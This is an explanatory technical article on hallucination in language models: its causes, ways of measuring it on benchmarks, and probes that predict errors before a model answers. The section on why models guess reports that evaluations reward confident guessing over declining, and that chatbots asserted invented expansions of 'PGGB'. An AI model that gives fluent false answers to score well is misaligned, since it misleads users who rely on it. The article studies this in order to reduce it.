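# Code-level techniques for predicting and reducing hallucinations in language models

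## What is a hallucination, and where can code act on it?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots, search assistants and coding agents produce answers by running such a program repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time, and no step in this procedure checks whether the answer is true.

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports what three chatbots answered when asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave wrong answers rather than declining to answer.

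### Factual errors and unfaithful statements

"Hallucination" covers two failures that call for different code. A factual error is a false statement about the world. An unfaithful statement is one the supplied source does not support, whether or not it is true. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with a passage that names an office's previous holder and a question about who holds it today.

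Say the passage is an old news article and the office is mayor. A model that copies the name from the article is faithful to it but factually wrong, while a model that gives the successor's name from memory is factually correct but unfaithful to the article. Any third name would be both unfaithful and factually wrong. If the user had asked who was mayor according to the article, the old name would have been the correct answer. A program that checks answers against the article will pass the outdated name and flag the current one, so an engineer has to decide which source to treat as authoritative for the task before writing the check.

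The literature has other labels for similar divisions, but they do not match exactly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls fabrications about a supplied document "closed-domain" and the rest "open-domain". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the PGGB paper, calls an error "intrinsic" if it contradicts the user's prompt. Its example is a model that counts two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

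### From prompt to finished text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector of numbers. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a new vector for each token, drawing on the tokens before it, and these vectors are the model's hidden states. At the top of the stack, the hidden state at the last position determines a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, write this step as

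z_t = u_t · r + b_t

where r is the final hidden state, u_t is a learned vector for token t, and b_t is a constant, zero in some models. To get probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. If only three tokens were in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A decoding rule then takes the likeliest token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again.

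The loop matters for repairs. Once the wrong person's name is in the text, every later token depends on it, and as Huang points out, adjusting those later tokens may only yield a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Code can act at several points along the way:

| Point on the path | What code can read | What code can change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The question and any documents | Add search results or instructions | Text only |
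| Hidden states | Vectors, through a probe (a small classifier trained on them) | The vectors themselves, which is called steering | Weights and hidden states |
| Logits | The probability of each candidate token | The scores, before the decoding rule picks a token | Token probabilities to read, logits to change |
| Finished text | Individual claims, or agreement among several sampled answers | Delete or rewrite claims | Text only |
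| Decision to answer | A risk score from any earlier point | Withhold the answer or part of it | Text only, plus whatever the score needs |

Text-only access means sending a prompt to a hosted model and getting an answer back. Some hosted services also return probabilities for the tokens in the answer. Reading or editing hidden states generally requires running the model on your own machines with hooks, small functions that run whenever a given layer finishes. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights before it receives a prompt.

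Methods differ in the compute and labelled data they require, as well as in the access they need to the model. Huang counts model weights, labelled examples, a search service and repeated runs of the model as separate resources. A method that compares ten sampled answers needs only the model's text output, but generating them takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. A probe adds little computation per answer, but someone has to collect labelled examples to train it.

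Nguyen and colleagues read a simple signal from ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters before the models produced any tokens. They took the highest logit among tokens that begin a substantive answer and subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin a reply such as "I don't know". The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or declined to in 97.6% of cases. On questions that had no answer, or whose answer was missing from the supplied passage, the difference still favoured answering 27% of the time on average.

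### Why models guess

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the weights until the model assigns high probability to a very large body of text. Kalai and Vempala proved that this objective leads to falsehoods about arbitrary facts even if the text contains no errors. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

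The argument starts from an old statistical estimate: the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample approximates how often fresh text would bring up a fact that the sample lacks. The next ingredient is calibration, meaning agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. (When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days.) A calibrated text generator has to produce unfamiliar statements roughly as often as real text does. But among unfamiliar statements it has no means of separating the few true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that output is false. Hence

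hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

where the small terms shrink as the training text grows and as true statements become rarer among plausible ones.

Kalai and colleagues extended the bound to models that receive prompts and whose training text includes "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

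Their proof uses the model as a classifier. The test set is half true statements, drawn as they occur in text, and half false ones, drawn evenly from E possible falsehoods. The classifier labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each falsehood it labels true makes up 1/(2E) of the test set, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability. True statements labeled false also count double if the model is calibrated, because the model then puts about as much probability below the threshold as real text does. True statements are too few to account for much of that probability, so the rest goes to falsehoods. The rate of generated errors is therefore at least twice the misclassification rate, minus the ratio of possible true statements to possible false ones and a term for miscalibration. If no pattern separates real birthdays from invented ones, the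 classifier does badly and the model has to generate errors.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation on very simple models that predict each item of a film record from the one before. Hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%. This slope of one half is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too. They also deliberately worsened calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40%.

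A model can also misstate facts that appeared in its training data. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, treat a model as a memory of limited size. Storing a fact with ten equally likely answers without loss takes about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 independent facts of this kind, and a model that stores more in the same space will recall some of them wrongly. When they trained Qwen3-8B on invented facts through an add-on of fixed size, its errors on those facts rose as their number grew.

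Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's setting, neither a bigger training set nor a deliberately uncalibrated model is enough by itself to prevent hallucinations. As long as the model produces statements from outside its training data, some of them will very probably be false. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

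Later training is supposed to remove such errors, and here Kalai and colleagues blame the graders. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may rate it below an answer that contains errors. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, any guess with some chance of being right beats declining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday: a random date is right one time in 365, and an admission of ignorance never scores. (A grader that deducts points for errors would make declining worthwhile below some level of confidence.)

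The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. Kalai and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. This is good evidence that the scoreboards favour guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores.

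None of these results makes hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem that way. The bound applies to a calibrated, pretrained model that answers from memory. A system that looks the fact up no longer depends on how often the training text mentioned it. No such bound applies to statements about a supplied document, since software can in principle compare each statement with the document and discard the unsupported ones. A system can also decline to answer. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, replies "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinates.

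Such a program would be of little use to most people. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) argues that a system can avoid hallucination by declining every question, so what matters is how many questions it can answer correctly without hallucinating.

### Measuring errors and the scores that predict them

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 80%, its selective risk is 10%, and it makes 8 errors per 100 questions asked. The last two figures are easy to confuse. On SimpleQA, 57% of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, compared with 79% for o4-mini. The gap was wider in errors per 100 questions asked, 21 against 77, because GPT-5-mini also answered fewer questions, with a coverage of only 37%.

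A system needs a risk score to decide which answers to withhold, and researchers usually evaluate that score by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a random false answer gets a higher risk score than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two false answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three true answers score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

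AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the scores can then no longer be read as probabilities. Scores can be read that way only if they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right are right. (In the theorems above, calibration applies to the probabilities with which the model generates statements, not to a confidence attached to an answer.) Calibration alone guarantees little. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues note that a model which is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

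"Predicting hallucination" can mean forecasting a model's overall error rate, estimating the risk of one question, or judging whether one finished claim is false. A team choosing between two models needs the error rate, which it can estimate by grading a sample of answers. The error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. If each of the 80 answers above is assigned a 10% risk, the scores are calibrated but their AUROC is 0.5. An estimate of one question's risk is most useful before the model answers, while software can still send the question to a search engine or decline it. Software can judge a claim only after the model has written it, but it can then also use the claim's exact wording, its token probabilities and relevant documents. A claim is also a smaller unit than an answer, and a long biography may contain only one false date.

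A good score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of a good score on the others. The logit difference that Nguyen and colleagues measured separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and datasets. Those figures don't measure how well it detects wrong answers, since a model can still get an answerable question wrong.

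## How is a model's hallucination rate measured?

How often a model will be wrong in a particular product depends on what users ask and on the documents and instructions that the software adds to their questions. An engineer therefore can't look up the rate and has to estimate it by asking the system realistic questions, grading the answers, and working out how far off the estimate could be.

### Drawing the questions and grading the answers

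For a product that already has users, the best test questions are a random sample from its logs. For a new product, people similar to its future users can write the questions, including some that have no answer, because real users will ask those too.

A random draw contains few questions of any rare kind, so a team that worries about a rare kind can draw extra ones and weight the results afterwards. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions about doses wrong, and 2 of 100 questions about opening hours. The plain average is 11%. If only a tenth of real questions concern doses, the rate users will meet is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. (The dose questions may still deserve a figure of their own, since those errors do more harm.)

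A test of hallucination rate should run the system with the same prompt, search tools and settings it will have after release, and it should require free-text answers. In a multiple-choice test, a model can find the answer by elimination and has no opportunity to invent details, such as a nonexistent court case.

Short answers need one label each. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, uses four labels for factual questions in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*: correct, incorrect, partial answer and not attempted. Long answers are harder to label because only part of one may be false. Usually, a language model splits the answer into separate claims and then labels each one. The percentage of claims that are false can be very different from the percentage of answers that contain a false claim. If 2% of claims are false and every answer contains ten claims,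 about 18% of answers contain at least one false claim when the errors fall at random. If the errors all fall in the same few answers, the figure could be as low as 2%.

People can label the answers, ideally with two people labelling each one and neither knowing which model wrote it. That is slow, so most large tests use a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is correct or supported. Its decisions depend heavily on what it can see. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the finished document but not the outside sources it cites. It instructs the judge to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail one merely because the judge can't open the source. That may be reasonable for grading office work, but a team that used the same instructions to measure hallucination would miss an invented reference in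 the right format.

### How many questions are enough?

If a team grades 300 answers and finds no errors, it can rule out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A model with a 1% error rate would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of giving 300 answers without an error. A rate of 0.9% remains quite possible. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

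When there are some errors, the team can report an interval. For 30 errors in 300 answers, the estimate is 10%, and a standard 95% interval (Wilson's, which remains reliable when errors are few) runs from about 7% to 14%. Halving the width takes four times as many questions, so with 120 errors in 1,200 answers the interval runs from 8.4% to 11.8%.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a model that has confused two people with the same name will probably get much of the biography wrong. If 300 answers contain ten claims each, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or roughly 1,070 independent ones. Code can account for this by drawing whole answers at random, with replacement, a few thousand times and recomputing the hallucination rate each time. The spread of those rates gives the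 confidence interval.

These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the questions don't resemble what users ask, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the hallucination rate on those questions, not of the rate users encounter.

### Correcting for a judge that makes mistakes

When a judge model flags false answers, its false alarms make up a larger share of the measured hallucination rate as the tested model becomes more accurate. Suppose the judge flags 90% of false answers but also 5% of true ones. If 10% of answers are false, it correctly flags 9% of all answers and wrongly flags 4.5%, so the measured rate is 13.5%. If only 2% are false, it correctly flags 1.8% and wrongly flags 4.9%. The measured rate is then 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three in four flags are false alarms.

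Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and their correction works here:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first case this gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is 10%. But people have to grade some answers of the same kind to measure the judge's two rates.

A simpler correction doesn't need the two rates separately. Say the judge flags 270 of 2,000 answers, or 13.5%. People and the judge then both grade another 300. The people find 32 false answers and the judge flags 42, with 28 in common. On these 300 the judge overstated the rate by 10 answers, or 3.3 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 10.2%, give or take about 3.1 points. Using only the 300 human labels would have given 10.7%, give or take 3.5 points. The 2,000 machine labels added very little precision because the judge disagreed with people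 on 18 of the 300 answers, and a more reliable judge would add more.

Changes in grading also affect public scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) updated several of its tests in August 2026 and attributed a slight rise in scores to more robust grading.

### What should the errors be divided by?

AA-Omniscience is Artificial Analysis' closed-book test of factual knowledge, meaning that models answer from memory with no documents or search. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

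incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Questions that the model got right drop out of this calculation. The figure tells an engineer how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, which is not the same as how often it is wrong. Take two models that each face 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 60, 30, 10 | 30, 20, 50 |
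| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 30/40 = 75% | 20/70 = 29% |
| Wrong, out of questions asked | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Wrong, out of answers given (selective risk) | 30/90 = 33% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Right minus wrong | 30 | 10 |

Model B looks far better by the AA-Omniscience rate, somewhat better by errors per question, and worse by selective risk. A team estimating how many false answers its product will give each day needs errors per question. A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs selective risk. The AA-Omniscience rate is mainly useful for checking whether a model declines to answer when it should.

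This made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 look worse than it was when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, against 63.6% for the earlier Claude Fable 5, but it also answered more questions correctly, 67.2% against 65.4%, so its rate was calculated over fewer questions. Multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly gives 23.8 errors per 100 questions for Fable 5.1 and 22.0 for Fable 5. The two models tied on the test's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, because Fable 5.1's extra correct answers offset its extra errors.

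When two models are equally accurate, the one with the higher hallucination rate also gives more wrong answers per question. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported 39% accuracy for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with hallucination rates of 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Each model failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly, so these rates correspond to about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions.

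### The current AA-Omniscience results

The first version of the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

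Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, as well as the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and fixed ambiguous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna judges the answers. Most models score lower on the new version, and the company warns against comparing scores between versions.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis. The gap implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Since the model failed to answer 21 in 100 correctly, its hallucination rate by the test's formula is above half. The most accurate model on the list therefore still tends to give a wrong answer, rather than decline, when it can't produce the right one.

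Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Each got at most about 4 questions in 100 wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's figure. LFM3-1.7B, which has around 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because declining to answer also lowers the rate. On the original test, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026.

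These numbers have sampling error too. With 3,000 questions, an accuracy of 79% has a margin of about 1.5 points either way. Fable 5.2's three highest effort settings scored 79%, 78% and 77%, so their margins overlap. Because all three were tested on the same questions, comparing their results question by question could detect smaller differences. The hallucination rate has a wider margin, about 4 points for Fable 5.2, because it depends only on the roughly 630 questions the model did not answer correctly, and that number shrinks as models become more accurate.

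The Fable scores also describe a system rather than a single model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, similar safeguards passed about 8% of the tasks in its main test suite to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These were mostly science questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience. Scores that include the safeguards are the right measure for customers, who get the safeguards too, but they make it harder to tell what the underlying model knows.

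### HalluHard: conversations with checked citations

AA-Omniscience questions have short answers and come one at a time. In many products, however, users have conversations with a model that writes several paragraphs, cites sources, and builds on its earlier answers, so an early mistake can spread. *HalluHard* (2026) tests this case with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A separate model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

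The grading is more thorough than most. A judge model extracts the claims from each answer, plans how to look for evidence, and fetches the full text of the sources, including PDFs. It then gives separate verdicts on whether the cited reference exists and whether its content supports the claim. A judge that only looked up titles would catch citations to nonexistent papers but miss real papers cited for findings they don't contain.

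On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a rate of about 60% without web search and just over 30% with it. The rate also changed with model size, reasoning effort, subject, and how far into the conversation the answer came. A team that tests only opening questions could therefore misjudge how often a chatbot hallucinates when users ask follow-ups.

Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so 30% may not be the current rate. The questions were also meant to be hard, so the rate could be far lower for an ordinary customer-service bot.

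### Why rates from different tests don't line up

Opus 4.5's hallucination rate of 60% on *HalluHard* is not comparable to Fable 5.2's rate of somewhat over half on AA-Omniscience, because the two tests measure different things. *HalluHard* checks the claims in long answers against their sources, while AA-Omniscience divides the number of wrong short answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Comparing the two rates would suggest that models barely improved in 2026, which neither test supports.

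Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers AA-Omniscience in the same section as the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard, which ranks models by how often their summaries contain unfaithful statements. AA-Omniscience measures factual errors instead, and a model that knows few facts could still summarise a document faithfully.

The penalty for an error varies as well. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a single material hallucination reduces a piece of work's score to zero, even if the work meets every other requirement. Scores may not be comparable even when the questions are the same. Artificial Analysis and the data company Surge AI both run the same tasks from a test called GDP.pdf, but they feed in the documents differently and use different judges. Artificial Analysis tells readers not to compare the two sets of scores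 directly.

Across 86 models, net scores on Artificial Analysis's public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This is good evidence that the published sample represents the hidden questions, and that developers hadn't gained much by training on it. But both sets contain the same kind of question, so the correlation doesn't show how well a public score predicts errors in a particular application, such as one at a hospital or a bank.

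One overall score may also not carry over to every field. In the original AA-Omniscience tests, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three different laboratories, and Jackson and colleagues suggest choosing a model by what the task demands instead of by general performance. A team can check this by grading four or five candidate models on a few hundred of its own questions and comparing the order with the public ranking. If the two agree, the public ranking is probably good enough for drawing up the next shortlist, but the team still has to measure the chosen model's error rate on its own questions.

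## Can the risk be estimated before the model answers?

Before the model answers, a program can estimate the risk only from the prompt. It can use the text of the question and, with access to the model's internals, the hidden states the model computes from that text. It can also alter the prompt and measure how the model's response changes. Predictors that use hidden states work moderately well on the kind of question they were trained on, but barely better than guessing on other kinds. The evidence is much weaker for calculators meant to give a mathematical bound on the risk.

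### Classifiers that read only the question

The simplest predictor sorts requests by type. HaluGate, a detector from the open-source project vLLM (2025), starts with a classifier that decides whether a prompt needs fact-checking. It flags a question about Einstein's birth date but not a request for a poem about autumn. This avoids unnecessary checks, but it doesn't estimate how likely a particular model is to get the birth date wrong. It can also miss hallucinations in code, because vLLM lists debugging Python among the prompts that need no check, and models can invent library functions.

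Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025), in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?*, trained a classifier called HalluciBot to predict errors from the question's text. To make the training labels, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each question five times, then answer the original and the five rewrites separately. A program compared the six answers with the reference answer and labeled the original question "yes" if any of them was wrong. They labeled 369,837 questions from 13 datasets this way, which took more than 2.2 million answers. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text model from 2019, to predict the label from the original question and a tag showing whether it came with a passage, answer choices or neither.

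The compute-intensive sampling happens only once, before deployment. After that, HalluciBot needs only the text of the question, so it also works with hosted models that don't expose probabilities or hidden states.

On 22,854 test questions, HalluciBot predicted the label correctly 69.5% of the time. It flagged 82.6% of the "yes" questions, and 70.3% of its flags were right. The harmonic mean of those two figures, the F1 score, was 76.0%. Because 59% of the test questions had the label "yes", a program that flagged every question would have an F1 score only slightly lower, about 74%. Watson and colleagues give no AUROC.

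The label is also a rough measure of risk because it treats a question with one wrong answer in six the same as a question with six, and the test set has similar numbers of both (2,757 and 3,019). Rewriting the questions also adds errors. GPT-3.5 got all six answers right on 56.4% of questions when the wording stayed the same, but on only 44.3% when the wording varied. So about 12 in 100 questions were labeled "yes" because of the rewriting, and some rewrites may have changed the question's meaning. A user who types the original wording faces less risk than the label suggests.

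The test questions differed from the training questions too. Over half of the training questions had neither a passage nor answer choices, whereas 94% of the test questions were multiple choice. The results therefore show little about open questions, the kind most chatbots receive.

Watson and colleagues also used HalluciBot to improve questions. GPT-3.5 wrote several versions of each flagged question, and HalluciBot picked the one it scored as safest. After this, 50.6% of the flagged questions were no longer flagged. But because HalluciBot both chose the new wording and scored the result, some of the gain may come from wording that lowers the predicted risk without lowering the real risk. The paper's headline figure of 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also generous, because it counts a question as correct if any one of several answers matches. By the same measure, rewriting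 without HalluciBot's guidance reached 92.9%.

The labels are based on GPT-3.5's errors, so a team would have to repeat the procedure for any other model by generating six answers per training question. Text-based prediction can also cover several models working together. In *Before Agents Speak*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared each AI agent's role description with the question and modelled how errors would spread between agents. Their predictions of which agents would fail had an average AUROC of 0.846.

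### Probes that read the prompt's hidden states

A text classifier can learn that questions about obscure people are hard, but it can't detect whether a given model has learned facts about a particular person. The model's hidden states may contain that information, and a probe can read them as soon as the model has processed the question.

The training labels are hard to define because the model hasn't answered yet and might answer in several ways. Most earlier work ran the model once, always taking the likeliest next token, and labelled the question by whether that answer was wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% over many different wrong ones, the right answer is still the likeliest single answer. This method therefore labels the question "safe", although a randomly sampled answer will be wrong 70% of the time.

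Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, instead sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the label. They prove that, for a fixed number of independent samples, no other unbiased estimate of the model's error probability has a lower variance. This is a standard result about coin flips, and it assumes the program marking the answers makes no mistakes. Ten samples still leave some noise. If the real risk is 70%, the label will be 60%, 70% or 80% about seven times in ten.

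Their probe also has to combine the vectors of all the prompt's tokens into one. A simple probe averages them, which gives "the" as much weight as a person's name. Miftakhova and Zaytsev used an attention probe, which learns a vector v and gives token j, with hidden state h_j, the weight

a_j = exp(v · h_j) / Σ_i exp(v · h_i)

The weights add up to 1, and tokens whose hidden states point in the same direction as v get larger weights. The probe takes the weighted average of the hidden states and passes it through a logistic regression, which returns a risk between 0 and 1. During training, the loss for a question labeled 0.7 is lowest when the probe predicts 0.7.

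They tested this on five models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of questions. SQuAD and Natural Questions ask for short facts from a passage, and HotpotQA requires the model to combine several facts. Averaged over the five models, their AUROCs were:

| Predictor | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the prompt | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
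| Probe on the plain average of hidden states | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Attention probe, label from one answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe, label from ten answers | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Same probe reading the finished answer instead | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement came from the attention weights, and the ten-answer labels added about 2 to 3 points. On HotpotQA, two of the five models had the same AUROC with either label. Individual results ranged from 0.59 for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA to 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B on SQuAD. Asking the model about its own ability was nearly useless, though larger models might do better.

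An AUROC of 0.78 is useful but modest. Suppose a model would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and software flags the 200 questions with the highest risk scores. If the scores for questions the model would get right and those it would get wrong follow bell curves of equal width, about 97 of the flags will be correct and 103 will be false alarms. The error rate among the 800 unflagged questions will be about 13%, compared with 20% for all 1,000. The benefit depends on what the software does with a flag. If it runs a search, a false alarm adds a short delay and costs a fraction of a cent, but if it declines to answer, the user loses a correct answer.

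Sampling more answers to create the labels does not always improve a probe. On MMLU-Pro, where the model picks one of ten options, an attention probe for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.74 with labels from one answer and only 0.57 with labels from ten. On RAGTruth, a set of longer answers based on documents, attention probes with one-answer labels scored between 0.56 and 0.67 on three models. Errors in long answers are harder to predict because many of them depend on what the model writes earlier in the answer.

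The best layer to read was usually in the middle of the model. Software could therefore stop the computation there for a question that it is going to decline or send elsewhere. Training is the computationally demanding part. For SQuAD alone, it required nearly 85,000 sampled answers to 8,456 questions for each model.

The prompts in the three main tests included a passage and told the model to use it. The probes therefore predicted how reliably a model finds an answer in supplied text, and the results may not carry over to closed-book questions. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each model and dataset and didn't test any probe on another dataset.

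Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) partly address both gaps in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. They use questions on trivia, school mathematics and medicine, without accompanying passages. They keep the model frozen and insert a few learned vectors into its input, where they act like extra words that exist in no language. Training adjusts these vectors and a simple probe together, so that the model's layers bring out information about errors that the probe can use. With hidden states of 4,096 numbers, five inserted vectors and the probe have 24,577 trainable parameters in total, a negligible addition to a model with billions.

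Mrykhin and Malykh tested probes of this kind on three Qwen3 models and three datasets. In eight of the nine combinations, a probe that read only the prompt beat an ordinary probe that read the finished answer. Those ordinary probes had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.82. Mrykhin and Malykh labelled each question by a single answer, so their results don't show whether one-answer or ten-answer labels work better.

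The inserted vectors change the model's hidden states, so they could also change its answer. To get the model's normal answer, software has to process the prompt twice, once with the vectors for the probe and once without them. The other probes don't need this second pass. Training took about 85 minutes on one high-end graphics processor for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

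Transfer to new topics was poor. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of the datasets and tested them on the third, without singling out the version that reads only the prompt:

| Dataset left out of training | Ordinary probe | Probe with inserted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

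Most of these are barely better than guessing. The test was hard because the three datasets differ in answer format as well as topic, and a probe might transfer better from cardiology to oncology, for example. Still, a team shouldn't expect a probe trained on a public dataset to work in its product. The team needs labelled questions from its own users and should recheck the AUROC whenever the mix of questions changes.

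### Does the model recognise the name?

These probes may partly detect whether the model has learned anything about the person or thing in the question. Gottesman and Geva tested this idea in 2024 with a probe called KEEN. According to Miftakhova and Zaytsev, KEEN reads the hidden states for the subject of a question and predicts how accurately the model will answer questions about that subject, before the model generates any tokens.

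*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for specific features inside Google's Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features from a large learned dictionary. Some features became active when the prompt named an athlete, film, city or song that the model could recall facts about, and others became active when it named one the model couldn't recall facts about.

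They then changed these features while the model ran, to test whether this affected its behaviour. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about names it had learned about, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about names it hadn't. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that something like name recognition affects whether the model answers.

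However, a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact in question. It may have learned a footballer's clubs but not his birthday, and recognising his name may make it more likely to produce a made-up date. A feature of this kind should therefore predict hallucinations best on questions about people and things the model has never learned about, and less well on obscure questions about famous ones.

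### The information budget

The predictors described so far learn from examples of right and wrong answers. *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2026) proposes a rule whose threshold comes from information theory instead of training data. The rule is for a narrow setting in which the model receives several pieces of evidence whose order shouldn't matter and has to make a decision that is either right or wrong, such as whether the evidence supports a claim.

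The order of the evidence often affects a language model's output, so the software shuffles the evidence several times and records the probability of the correct outcome under each order (q_1, q_2 and so on). The rule also requires a reference probability r that this outcome is correct, which comes from a verifier such as a database lookup or a set of software tests. The user chooses a target error rate h.

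To compare probabilities, the rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two yes-or-no probabilities a and b is

KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))
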